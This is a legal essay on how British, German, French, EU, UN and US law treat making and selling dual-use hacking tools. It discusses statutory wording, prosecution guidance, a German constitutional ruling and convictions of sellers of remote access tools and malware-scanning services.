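Parliament added section 3A to Britain's Computer Misuse Act through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*. The official notes to that Act give two reasons: a "ready and growing market" in hacking tools, which organised criminals were using more and more, and the country's obligations under Article 6. The current text, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, contains three offences:

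- making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article, intending someone to use it to commit a computer misuse offence or assist in one;
- supplying an article, or offering to, while "believing that it is likely to be used" for such an offence;
- obtaining an article, either to use it for such an offence or with a view to someone supplying it for one.

In 2006 the offence of obtaining an article covered only people who expected it to be passed on to others. Parliament later extended the offence to people who want the article for their own crimes. Possession alone is still not an offence.

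An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form. The section has nothing like "designed or adapted primarily", so a prosecutor need not show that the program itself was criminal. Guilt depends on the defendant's state of mind, an approach the Convention's drafters had considered and rejected. Britain also lowered the mental requirement, since a seller can hold the required belief while sincerely hoping that nobody will misuse the tool.

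A programmer who writes a tool that he thinks criminals will probably use does not commit the belief offence until he supplies the tool or offers to. Section 3A has no exemption for authorised testing, but one is less necessary because the underlying offences require unauthorised acts. A consultant who tests a bank's systems at the bank's request commits none of them, and the person who sold him tools for that job has not helped a crime. But a consultant who posts a password cracker online for other consultants also makes it available to people nobody has vetted. His good purpose means he lacks the intent that one offence requires, but he could still commit the belief offence if he thinks criminals will probably use the tool.

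Much then depends on "likely", which the Act does not define. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who followed the bill, reports in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* that the Home Office suggested during its passage that "likely" would be a 50 per cent test. That would have given toolmakers a rough threshold, since misuse would have to be about as probable as not.

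According to the official notes to the 2006 Act, if a seller supplied a quantity of articles, the prosecution must prove its case about one or more particular articles. It is not enough that he believed a certain proportion of them would go to criminals. This supports reading "article" as the individual copy, which is more favourable to sellers. That reading fits a box of discs better than a file on a website, where there is one file and no fixed number of copies. The notes are also an aid to reading the Act rather than part of it.

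### The prosecutors' five questions

The Home Office had promised that guidance for prosecutors would clear up the meaning of "likely". A minister told a House of Lords committee to expect it by the end of the summer of 2007, and the Crown Prosecution Service published it on the last day of December. It did not mention 50 per cent. Prosecutors were to ask instead:

- Did someone develop the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a computer misuse offence?
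- Is it available commercially on a wide scale, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installed base?
- In what context did the offender use it, compared with its original purpose?

Clayton liked the start of the first question, and wrote that a law with the words "primarily" and "deliberately" in it would have been sensible to begin with. He was less impressed with the rest. The question about commercial channels seems to be based on the assumption that software is generally sold, although many of the tools defenders rely on are free. He thought the question about context rather missed the point of dual use. He did think Perl, a programming language with millions of users, had a large enough installed base for people to distribute it "without qualms".

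Readers of the post found further problems. One noticed that a program cannot be both "primarily" and solely for crime. Another applied the five questions to the National Health Service's unfinished computer system and concluded that, on balance, it was a hacking tool. A third pointed out that a new tool has no installed base and no record of legitimate use, so the next Nmap would fail two of the tests when it was first released.

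Struan Robertson, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, took a milder view in a news story that the Computer Crime Research Center reposted. He said security researchers "might find some comfort in this guidance", because prosecutors had to establish criminal intent. That is true of the offence of supplying a tool with intent, but the comfort is doubtful for someone charged with supplying one in the belief that it was likely to be misused, because that offence does not require criminal intent.

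Both men were discussing a document about whom to charge, but as Clayton noted, a court would decide guilt on the words of the Act. The five questions restore something like the purpose test that Parliament had left out, but they only guide prosecutors' judgement, and the service can rewrite them at any time.

The Crown Prosecution Service still lists the same five questions and still gives no percentage. It now also tells prosecutors to look at what the article does and "what, if any, thought the suspect gave to who would use it". For example, it contrasts circulating a tool to a closed and vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. This is the most practical advice in the document for a seller, because he can vet customers and later prove that he did.

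Following this advice can hurt a seller. If he considers carefully who might download his program and concludes that many of them will be criminals, he has formed the belief that the prosecution needs to prove, whereas a seller who never thought about it may have no belief at all. Some readers of Clayton's post disagreed about disclaimers for the same reason. One thought that a distributor who made users accept terms forbidding illegal use would shift responsibility to them, while another replied that such terms would prove he had foreseen the misuse. The terms probably prove that he foresaw misuse but not that he believed it was likely, so they are weak evidence for either side.

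In February 2020 the service added a list of public interest factors for all offences under the Act. Prosecutors now weigh the damage to the victim, whether the main purpose was financial gain, any sophisticated attempt to hide the offender's identity, and the offender's age, maturity and mental health. The CyberUp Campaign criticised the updated guidance in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020). The campaign wants statutory protection for security researchers, which is a broader issue than the meaning of "likely".

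### Convictions under section 3A

Goncalo Esteves, a young man from Colchester, ran reFUD.me, a website where customers paid to check whether antivirus programs would recognise their malware, according to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*. "FUD" stood for "Fully UnDetectable". Esteves also sold two products for disguising malware, Cryptex Reborn and Cryptex Lite, and gave users technical support. The site ran from October 2011 to November 2015 and was attractive because it did not alert antivirus firms to what customers uploaded, according to The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* (2018).

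Esteves first pleaded not guilty and insisted he had designed his software for legitimate use, SecurityWeek reports. Antivirus programs sometimes flag harmless software by mistake, and an honest developer might pay to check whether they would flag his. But he would want the antivirus firms to learn of the mistake and fix it, so a service that kept the results from them would be of little use to him. In January 2018 Esteves changed his plea and admitted two charges under section 3A, which Enterprise Times (2018) lists, and one of money laundering. The judge sent him to prison for two years. The authorities said he had received about £32,000 for his services, according to SecurityWeek, while The Register reported estimated Bitcoin gains of half a million pounds.

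Prosecutors also used section 3A against Lewys Martin, who attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police and targeted two private individuals. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, he pleaded guilty to offences of unauthorised access and impairment and to one offence under section 3A, and the Court of Appeal upheld his two-year sentence. The summary describes him as an attacker who had a tool rather than a seller, and he faced the section 3A charge in addition to charges for the attacks themselves.

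Neither man went to trial, so no jury had to decide what "likely" means. Both cases were also fairly easy to prosecute, because Esteves advertised undetectability to people with something to hide and Martin had carried out the attacks, so the cases give little guidance to someone who sells a scanner.

Prosecutors may also prefer to use section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, under which making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, compared with two under section 3A. The Crown Prosecution Service gives phishing emails and cloned websites as examples of what prosecutors could charge under the Act. The gap that Article 6 leaves for fraud tools therefore hardly exists in English law, where their sellers face the heavier penalty.

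### Section 202c of the German Criminal Code

Germany's version, Section 202c, took effect on 11 August 2007. It applies to anyone who, in preparation for the crime of spying on data or intercepting it, makes, obtains, sells, distributes or otherwise makes accessible passwords, or computer programs "whose purpose is" the commission of such a crime. It also covers preparation for data alteration and computer sabotage. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison.

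Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out the history of the wording in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009). The government first explained that crime need not be a program's only purpose, so long as it was one of them. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, objected that the offence was very broad and asked whether it protected people who use hacking tools to check their own systems. The government replied that dual-use tools fell outside the offence. Parliament's legal affairs committee added that courts should read the section in line with Article 6, so that it covered only malware, meaning programs designed or made primarily for crime.

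The text did not change. The word "primarily" appeared in the committee's report but not in the statute, and the section had no exemption for authorised testing. A security consultant who read only the Criminal Code could reasonably worry that it covered their work.

Somebody soon filed a criminal complaint against the head of the Federal Office for Information Security, the German government's own computer security agency. The agency's website offered a package of security programs that included John the Ripper, a password cracker, so that users could test how strong their own passwords were. *Die Kriminalisierung von Dual-Use-Software* (Albrecht, 2014), a doctoral study from the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg, describes the episode.

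Three people took their objections to the Constitutional Court. The first managed a security firm that broke into clients' networks at their request and reported the weaknesses. His staff used dual-use analysis tools, but they also collected programs from anonymous hacker forums that had probably been written for illegal break-ins. The second was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools, including Nmap, and put them on his homepage for anyone to download. He warned the students not to attack other people's machines, but admitted that he expected a few of them to do so and had heard of cases. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing a system that included Nmap would make him a criminal.

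The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the section wrongly assumed a program has a single identifiable purpose. It argued that the purpose depends on the situation in which somebody uses the program. It added that criminals would go on downloading malware from foreign sources, while the section made defensive work harder. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, a professional society of computer scientists, agreed that a program's purpose cannot be defined in technical terms.

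### The decision of 18 May 2009

The court declined to admit any of the complaints. A person can challenge a German statute directly only if it affects him personally, and the judges found that section 202c did not cover what the three complainants had described. They therefore did not rule on whether the section was constitutional. But they had to interpret the section to reach that finding, and people cite the decision for that interpretation.

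Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that section 202c does not cover a program merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for computer crime. The judges consulted three dictionaries, including the Brothers Grimm's, and found that "purpose", the word used in the section, means an aim that somebody pursues. They also noted that the legislature had referred explicitly to suitability in the section on counterfeiting. They held that stretching "purpose" to cover mere suitability would breach the constitutional rule that a criminal law must be definite. The court rejected as untenable some legal scholars' view that section 202c covered dual-use tools in general.

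On the court's reading, a program has a criminal purpose if someone developed or modified it with the intention that it be used to commit one of the listed crimes, and if there are outward signs of that intention. The court suggested that these signs could be found in the program itself, if its construction reveals what it is for, or in the manufacturer's sales policy and advertising, if these clearly aim at illegal use. For the point about advertising, the judges cited a German scholar who had drawn parallels with copyright law and American court decisions, so the reasoning is closely related to the inducement rule in *Grokster*. The judges left the details to the criminal courts.

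This partly answers the Chaos Computer Club. The judges treated purpose as a matter of the developer's intention rather than a technical property of code, and they required evidence of that intention that anyone can inspect. A name like "Fully UnDetectable" would be such evidence.

The professor and the Linux user fell outside the offence at this first step, because they had shown only that Nmap and similar programs could be misused and had not pointed to any criminal intention on the developers' part. Given where the manager's forum programs came from and how people distributed them, the court thought it quite possible that their developers had written them for crime. The manager therefore had to rely on his own state of mind.

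The court there started from the prevailing view among legal scholars that conditional intent is sufficient, while noting that the view had critics. A supplier can accept a crime he dislikes if he puts up with it for the sake of another goal, which in a business would usually be the sale. The judges added a protection, though, by requiring concrete facts in the individual case to distinguish acceptance from mere carelessness.

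The manager did not have conditional intent, because his staff attacked only clients who had agreed to it, and an authorised attack is not a crime. For that purpose he could obtain real malware and share it within the firm, even if it came from a forum whose other users probably had bad intentions. The court advised him to document his procedures and his clients' consent to reduce any remaining risk.

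According to paragraph 75, a person commits the offence, even if his own plans are entirely lawful, when he passes a criminal program to people he has no reason to trust and expects and accepts that some of them will misuse it. Posting the program freely on the internet suggests such intent, because he can no longer keep track of who has it. So does offering it in a forum whose members are likely to be criminals. The court treated these facts as evidence and did not say that open posting proves intent in every case.

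The warning applies only to programs that already have a criminal purpose. The professor had put Nmap on a public homepage knowing that a few students would abuse it, which looks rather like conditional intent. The judges left that question open because Nmap did not have a criminal purpose. He would not have this protection in Britain, where section 3A covers any article. He would have to say that he did not think any particular copy was likely to be misused, and hope that Nmap's widespread use persuaded the prosecutor.

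Relying on the developer's intention gives an odd result if a trader advertises a legitimate scanner to thieves without changing it. The developer had no criminal aim, and the advertising is not the manufacturer's, so on a literal reading of the decision the scanner still has no criminal purpose. A prosecutor would have to charge the trader with helping a particular customer's crime. The *Grokster* test handles this case better because it depends on each distributor's own promotion. If the trader modifies the scanner for criminal use, however, his own intention counts. Most model sellers modify what they sell, so this gap may matter less for them than for plain resellers.

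Albrecht thought the decision had left the sensitive points unresolved, above all where lawful handling of malware ends and criminal preparation begins, and that the security industry still feared prosecution. His study compares how German and European law describe forbidden programs, and it rejects both the purpose test and the marketing test. In his view, purpose and marketing are evidence of a person's intentions, which legislators have treated as if they were properties of a program. He also thinks the tests protect the wrong thing. A tester has to behave outwardly just like an attacker, so he gains little when a court declares a program innocent, and the same ruling frees the program for criminals.

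He proposes an offence covering any program that someone can use directly to commit a listed crime. Makers would be guilty only if they firmly intended someone to use the program for that crime, while for sellers and distributors ordinary intent, including conditional intent, would be enough. The proposal would exempt people who act to defend against such programs, for instance by publishing an exploit so that others can fix the flaw.

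This proposal is close to the option that the Budapest drafters rejected, though it is tidier than section 202c and Albrecht is right that purpose is hard to pin down. A security researcher could rely on the exemption, but a company that sells ordinary remote administration software could not, because it isn't defending anyone against malware. The company surely knows that some buyers will use the software to spy, so its freedom to trade might depend on whether a court thinks it has "accepted" this. The purpose test, though vague, would end such a case before anyone had to examine the company's state of mind.

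### France, the European Union and the United Nations

The table compares three other provisions that use the same elements: Article 323-3-1 of the French Criminal Code, Article 7 of the European Union's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems, and Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime.

| Provision | What it covers | What makes the supplier guilty | Status in December 2026 |
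|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 323-3-1 | Importing, possessing, offering, transferring or making available programs or data designed or specially adapted for computer offences | Doing so knowingly and without a "legitimate motive"; research and computer security are named examples of such motives | In force since 2004 |
| EU, Article 7 | Much the same acts of supply as Budapest Article 6, for programs designed or adapted primarily for crime and for passwords; not simple possession | Acting without right and intending that someone use the tool for an offence | In force; member states had to comply by September 2015 |
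| UN, Article 11 | Nearly the same items and acts as Budapest Article 6, including possession | Acting without right and with criminal intent; authorised testing is exempt | Open for signature until 31 December 2026; needs 40 ratifications |

Under the French rule, liability depends on the supplier's reason for having or offering the tool, and he does not also have to want anyone to commit a crime with it. A security researcher can easily give a legitimate reason, but a hobbyist who collects viruses needs a court to accept curiosity as one. The wording does not openly reverse the burden of proof, but the person with the tool is the one who knows why he has it, so in practice he will usually have to explain himself. French law is also severe by British standards, because the supplier faces the same maximum penalty as someone who commits the computer offence itself.

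The EU directive closely follows the Budapest Convention, and its preamble also calls for direct intent. But Albrecht found that while the English text of the Commission's 2010 proposal required an intention that someone use the tool for crime, the German text described an offence without that requirement. He attributed this to a faulty translation. A legislature that followed the German draft would have criminalized people who lacked that intention and whom the English draft protected.

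The UN convention keeps the Budapest wording on tools, including the intent requirement and the exemption for testing, and could extend it to a much larger group of countries. Russia, which had long wanted a UN treaty to replace the European one, brought the proposal to the General Assembly in 2019. It passed by 79 votes to 60, with the United States, Britain, Japan and most European states against (Watney, *The Legal Pitfalls to Ratification of the United Nations Convention Against Cybercrime*). During the negotiations, Russia and China favoured broad criminalisation, and governments closer to the Budapest Convention resisted it. The Assembly adopted the final text on 24 December 2024.

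Seventy-two states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists four more signatures on 25 September 2026, by India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino. In October 2026, a Russian prosecution official put the total at 95, as reported in *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* by Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet.

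Signing the convention does not bind a country to its terms, and ratification has been slow. VOV World reported in spring 2026 that Vietnam was among the first three states to ratify. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

Governments are still arguing about how to run the UN convention. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how far campaign groups and other outsiders may take part in the meetings that will oversee it, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026) in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. In January 2027 they are due to consider negotiating a protocol, which Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, regards as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Watney notes that a protocol could add crimes that the convention leaves out. At least 60 states would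 have to back a protocol before it could be put forward, and governments could then adopt it by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus.

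## 2010–2026: Small sellers of remote access tools and stalkerware

The United States ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006 but reserved the right not to apply the part of Article 6 that covers supplying programs designed to damage data or disrupt computers. It still has no general offence of selling hacking tools. Yet American judges have given several sellers sentences longer than two years, the maximum under section 3A in Britain. Prosecutors have usually charged these sellers with taking part in their customers' crimes.

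To do that, they need evidence of what the seller knew and wanted. Much of this evidence has come from sellers' advertisements and their messages helping customers.

### Charging a seller with a customer's crime

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its offences, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, include trafficking in passwords and similar means of access, but not trafficking in programs. The offence that best fits malware is knowingly transmitting a program and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. But a seller sends the program to a customer who wants it, and the damage comes later, when the customer installs it on somebody else's computer.

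Prosecutors connect the seller to that later act by charging him with conspiracy or with aiding and abetting, which carries up to ten years when the customer's crime is intentional damage. According to a U.S. Department of Justice plea agreement with David Bukoski, who sold attacks that flood websites with traffic, the government must prove that the helper knowingly and intentionally aided the offence, and that he acted before it was complete, with "the knowledge and intention of helping a person commit" it. An agreement to sell software is not enough for a conspiracy charge.

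Both routes therefore depend on the seller's intention, and a seller can usually say that he only intended to make money.

### Sugar, morphine and guns

American courts settled the basic rule for suppliers in two cases from the 1940s. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), merchants had sold sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal stills, and some of the merchants probably knew about the stills. The Supreme Court held that the merchants had not joined the distillers' conspiracy, because prosecutors had not shown that they knew the conspiracy existed. In the appeals court, Judge Learned Hand had gone further and said that a seller must promote the buyer's venture and "make it his own".

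In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company, supplied morphine to a doctor named Tate in a small South Carolina town. By 1940 he was buying five or six thousand half-grain tablets a month. The federal narcotics bureau had told the company that an average doctor needed no more than about 400 tablets of half that strength a year. It had also warned the company that doctors with drug convictions were buying from it. Direct Sales kept filling the orders and gave discounts for large quantities.

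The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. Morphine was tightly restricted, so the company could tell what Tate was doing from the size of his orders, whereas a large order for sugar, which anybody may buy, reveals little about the buyer. The company's sales methods also showed that it wanted him to continue. The justices added that a seller who knows the buyer plans to use the goods illegally is not always a conspirator, even if the goods are restricted.

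A remote access tool is more like sugar than morphine, since anyone may lawfully sell one and no regulator has estimated how many copies an honest customer needs. Most customers buy only one copy, so the size of an order reveals little. A prosecutor who wants evidence as revealing as Tate's morphine orders has to look at what customers asked the seller for and how he answered.

The Supreme Court has restated the rule twice in recent years, both times in favour of the supplier. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The companies knew the group used their platforms, but the justices unanimously held that this was not enough to make them liable, because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no real connection with the attack.

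The defendants in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) were closer to toolmakers. Mexico alleged that American gun makers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. The suit was civil, but the Court applied the criminal law of aiding and abetting. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers took part in the illegal sales and wanted them to succeed. A merchant who sells on the open market does not become an accomplice just because he knows some buyers will misuse the goods. The makers also produced some models that appealed to cartel members, but this did not matter because law-abiding customers liked them too.

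In the United States, a seller who is practically certain that a few of his thousand buyers are criminals, but doesn't know which ones, has a good defence. He loses much of that defence if a buyer asks how to get the program onto a stranger's computer and he replies with instructions.

### NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Hot Springs, Arkansas, sold a remote access tool called NanoCore. He built it in 2014 and advertised it as a utility for managing computers remotely, according to SecurityWeek. Its users could also steal passwords and messages and secretly switch on a victim's webcam. When the FBI arrested him, The Daily Beast published a sympathetic article, "FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One", about when a programmer becomes criminally responsible for what his users do.

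Overlawyered's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* (2017) quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who told The Daily Beast that the case was a dual-use one. He said criminal liability in such cases typically requires "a pretty clear intent to promote the criminal use instead of the legitimate ones". That requirement is close to the *Grokster* test for copyright.

Huddleston claimed to have scolded customers who misused NanoCore. When they boasted online about illegal use, he revoked their licences with Net Seal, a second program of his that checked whether a copy had been paid for. Criminals then pirated NanoCore and spread it in phishing campaigns. He said he grew tired of the trouble and sold both programs to another member of the forum where he did business, for about $60,000. He used the money to move out of a trailer and buy a house. He also complained of a double standard,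 because hackers had used commercial products such as TeamViewer for years without the FBI raiding the companies that made them.

Huddleston's choice of forum weakened this account. He sold NanoCore on Hackforums, which KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, describes as overrun with low-skilled young hackers looking for point-and-click tools. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint who had studied the forum at length, told the site that anyone who sold a tool there while scolding buyers for spying was, at best, "the most naive software developer on the Earth". She also gave a reason to doubt that honest administrators shopped there. Developers of such tools had been known to take over the machines of their customers' victims, and an administrator who installed one on his own network ran the same risk.

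Some readers of the article objected that where a person advertises should not decide whether he is a criminal, and they were right that it can't do so alone. Security researchers visit such forums too, and under the rule in *Smith & Wesson*, the fact that a market contains many bad customers would carry little weight. In Germany, offering a program with a criminal purpose on such a forum suggests conditional intent, which may be enough for guilt, but an American prosecutor needs evidence that the seller wanted to help buyers commit crimes.

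Prosecutors claimed to have evidence against Huddleston in two places. One was Net Seal, which Zachary Shames, a Virginia college student, used to sell Limitless, a program that records what victims type. According to the indictment, Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston, and Limitless went to more than 3,000 people, who used it on over 16,000 computers. Shames had already pleaded guilty. Huddleston said that Net Seal blocked criminals and was "the exact opposite of aiding and abetting". Nixon answered that it was part of a payment system. Sellers on Hackforums valued anyone who could get payments through, because PayPal kept suspending their accounts.

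The other evidence was a set of Skype logs in which Huddleston routinely helped buyers work out how to break into computers secretly, as KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported. In April 2017, before prosecutors produced the logs, Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought the government might struggle against such a sympathetic defendant.

Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017), he admitted that he had intended people to use his products maliciously. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison in February 2018. The department's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) estimates that NanoCore's users had infected or tried to infect more than 100,000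 computers, up from the government's earlier estimate of tens of thousands.

The admission put Huddleston in the most blameworthy group, sellers who want the crime to happen. It also left The Daily Beast's question open. A programmer who actually disapproved of misuse and revoked licences would have a much better case, although each revocation would also prove that he knew about another criminal customer.

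### Help desks and hidden features

Colton Grubbs, a 21-year-old from Kentucky, ran a similar business on the same forum under the name "KFC Watermelon". He sold LuminosityLink for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers by his own admission, and more than 8,600 by Europol's count. He too first claimed that it was a legitimate tool for system administrators. SiliconANGLE reports that he gave customers free support and used private messages to answer questions about controlling victims' computers "without authorization or detection". According to the indictment, he also recruited others to answer such questions on Skype.

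He made things worse when he learned that an FBI search was coming. He hid a phone and a debit card, removed the hard drives from his apartment, and three days later moved more than 114 bitcoin to new addresses. An honest seller might also panic, but he would have less reason to hide his customer support records.

Grubbs pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes* says he knew that "some customers" would use the program on victims. Under *Smith & Wesson*, that knowledge alone would not be enough. The messages mattered more because they tied him to particular people who had told him what they planned to do.

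Alex Yücel's product gave prosecutors another kind of evidence, because it had two features that no system administrator needs. Yücel, a Swede, owned Blackshades, which sold a $40 remote access tool of the same name to several thousand people in more than 100 countries. The tool's "spreaders" sent links from an infected computer to the victim's friends, in messages that seemed to come from the victim, and anyone who clicked could infect their own machine. Another function searched hard drives for 16-digit numbers, which were likely to be credit card numbers.

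Yücel still argued that remote access tools are legal, and that the CFAA was too vague for him to know that his was different. Judge Castel (2015) rejected the argument in *United States v. Yucel*. He wrote that an employee who lets a technician take over his computer has agreed to a change that benefits him. But a computer with Blackshades secretly installed, he reasoned, no longer responds only to its owner's commands, which is "damage" in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the intruder later erases every trace.

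This distinguishes lawful from unlawful use by whether the owner consented, which depends on what the customer does. It would treat a customer who used TeamViewer to spy in the same way, and it doesn't explain when the maker of a tool shares the blame. Yücel shared the blame because of his software's features and because his paid staff advertised it on hacker forums and answered customers' questions. The government also said that he had stolen card numbers himself. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 57 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware That Enabled Users Around The World*. Two of his customers also went to prison. One, who had spied on victims through their webcams, got a year and a day.

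Prosecutors have continued to look for this evidence. In February 2024 they announced charges against Daniel Meli, whom police had arrested in Malta, over a program called Warzone RAT. They alleged that he sold it on hacking forums, gave buyers online support, and offered teaching materials, including an e-book. They charged him under the CFAA and with selling and advertising an interception device, an offence that prosecutors have also used against stalkerware.

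### Scan4You before a jury

Huddleston, Grubbs and Yücel all pleaded guilty, so the government never had to prove its case at trial. The two sides negotiate the facts in a plea agreement, and no judge or jury decides whether those facts would have been enough to convict after a contested trial. A seller with a respectable defence might still sensibly plead guilty to avoid the risk of a much longer sentence. The charges that Grubbs admitted carried up to 25 years in prison, and he received two and a half.

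Ruslans Bondars did go to trial. He and a childhood friend, Jurijs Martisevs, ran Scan4You. It offered much the same service as Goncalo Esteves's website in Britain, and it also promised not to share customers' files with antivirus companies.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cyber-Criminal Residing in Latvia Convicted for Role in Operation of Counter Antivirus* (2018) reports that a customer used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from one retailer, and that the theft cost the retailer $292 million. The developer of Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers, built Scan4You into his product.

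Bondars said he had created a legitimate service, had never communicated with its customers, and knew nothing of their plans. He tried to show that people had lawful reasons to want anonymity. His lawyers claimed that Trend Micro, an antivirus company, had improperly accessed Scan4You's administration page and given the FBI what it found. If antivirus companies behave like that, a developer with confidential files might well prefer not to share them with those companies.

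In May 2018, the jury convicted him of two conspiracies, including one to commit wire fraud, and of aiding and abetting computer intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 14 years, compared with two years for Esteves.

Bondars argued on appeal that the judge had wrongly refused to tell jurors that a simple buyer-seller relationship is not a conspiracy. The appeals court thought that other instructions had covered the point and that the evidence went far beyond ordinary sales. *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (Diaz, 2020) describes how Bondars and Martisevs used the service for their own malware, advertised it on hacker forums and made agreements with prolific hackers. Martisevs sent Bondars an article about criminal scanning services and added, "This is all about us." They discussed scaling back but carried on as usual.

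The harder question was how Bondars could intend crimes whose details he did not know. Judge Diaz relied on *United States v. Zambrano* (1985), in which a man sold blank plastic cards that others turned into counterfeit credit cards. He knew this and kept supplying them. Nobody would have bought the cards except to misuse them, so the Zambrano court inferred that he intended the misuse. Diaz drew the same inference about Bondars from a product that was labeled a "malware scan" and carried advertisements for malware.

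That reasoning is sound for a product with hardly any honest buyers. It would be weaker for NanoCore and would fail for Nmap. The decision is also unpublished, so it does not bind later judges in the same circuit, and it came before *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. Bondars would probably lose again today because he used Scan4You for crime himself and sought out hackers as customers. The owner of a scanning service who had only kept quiet about its users might have a better chance.

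### Marcus Hutchins and the sale of malware

Marcus Hutchins's case raised the question of whether selling malware is itself a crime, which cases like Scan4You and NanoCore tend to obscure. Hutchins was a British security researcher who became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, malware that had spread across the world. That August, the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas over Kronos, an earlier program for stealing bank logins. In its indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) alleged that a co-defendant had offered Kronos for $3,000, advertised it on the criminal marketplace AlphaBay, and sold a copy for about $2,000.

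Orin Kerr, a law professor and authority on the CFAA, called the prosecution unusual and problematic, according to HeraldNet's *Computer law expert says British hacker arrest problematic*. The damage offence requires an intention to damage computers, and two people who agree to make and sell a program may not care whether the buyer ever uses it. Prosecutors would need to show that the sellers shared the aim of causing damage, or meant to help a buyer cause it.

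Hutchins's lawyers built on these doubts when they asked the judge to dismiss the case, as emptywheel's *After Reiterating Orin Kerr's Arguments, MalwareTech Asks for the Indictment to Be* (2018) recounts. They pointed out that the word "malware" does not appear in the CFAA, and argued that whatever people call a piece of software, the Act is concerned with "what an actor uses it to do". They also argued that copying data out of a computer does not damage it, and that a program is not a "device" under the wiretapping law the government had also invoked.

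The judge, Joseph Stadtmueller, refused to dismiss any of the charges. He reasoned that stealing sensitive data impairs its integrity, which is part of the Act's definition of damage. He accepted that a program needs a computer to intercept messages, but reasoned that the computer also needs the program. Most courts that had considered the question had been willing to treat software as a device. Kerr's main point was about intention, but the indictment only had to allege the necessary intent, and whether the government could prove it was a matter for trial.

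In April 2019 Hutchins pleaded guilty to two of the ten counts, one for conspiracy and one under the wiretapping law, each carrying up to five years in prison (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). In July Stadtmueller sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release, and said that WannaCry was far more damaging than the malware Hutchins had written (Associated Press, 2019).

*Marcus Hutchins plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code* (2019) argues that the government's case was weak in important respects and that there was no evidence Hutchins himself intended to harm computers. Tor Ekeland, a defence lawyer, exaggerated when he warned that the government's theory might make felons of half the American software industry, since very few companies sell programs for stealing bank logins. A jury could reasonably infer from the design of a product like Kronos that the seller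 meant to help thieves, much as Judge Diaz did with Scan4You. But Kerr was right that this is an inference about intention, which jurors may refuse to draw, and that Congress has not made the sale itself an offence under the CFAA.

### Section 2512

The wiretapping law comes closer to doing so. Congress wrote section 2512 of the federal criminal code in 1968, when the typical product was a hidden microphone. A seller commits the offence if:

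- he intentionally makes, possesses or sells a device;
- its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting spoken, telephone or electronic communications;
- he knows this, or has reason to know it;
- he knows or has reason to know that the device has crossed or will cross state or national borders, or go through the mail.

The maximum sentence is five years. A seller can be convicted even if no customer uses the device and the seller does not want anyone to. "Reason to know" is easier to prove than the British "believing" because it covers sellers who failed to notice the obvious. The word "primarily" protects dual-use products, as it does in the Budapest Convention. The section exempts people who work under contract for American government bodies, but not private investigators.

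A separate part of the section makes it a crime to advertise a device of this kind, or to advertise "any other" device in a way that promotes its use for secret interception. The second rule covers a trader who promotes an innocent product to spies. Germany's section 202c has trouble reaching such a trader.

Section 2512 covers only interception. Ransomware that encrypts a victim's files does not intercept anything, and on the usual reading, neither does a program that only copies documents already stored on a computer. Stalkerware fits the section very well because customers buy it to secretly read a partner's messages.

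### StealthGenie and pcTattletale

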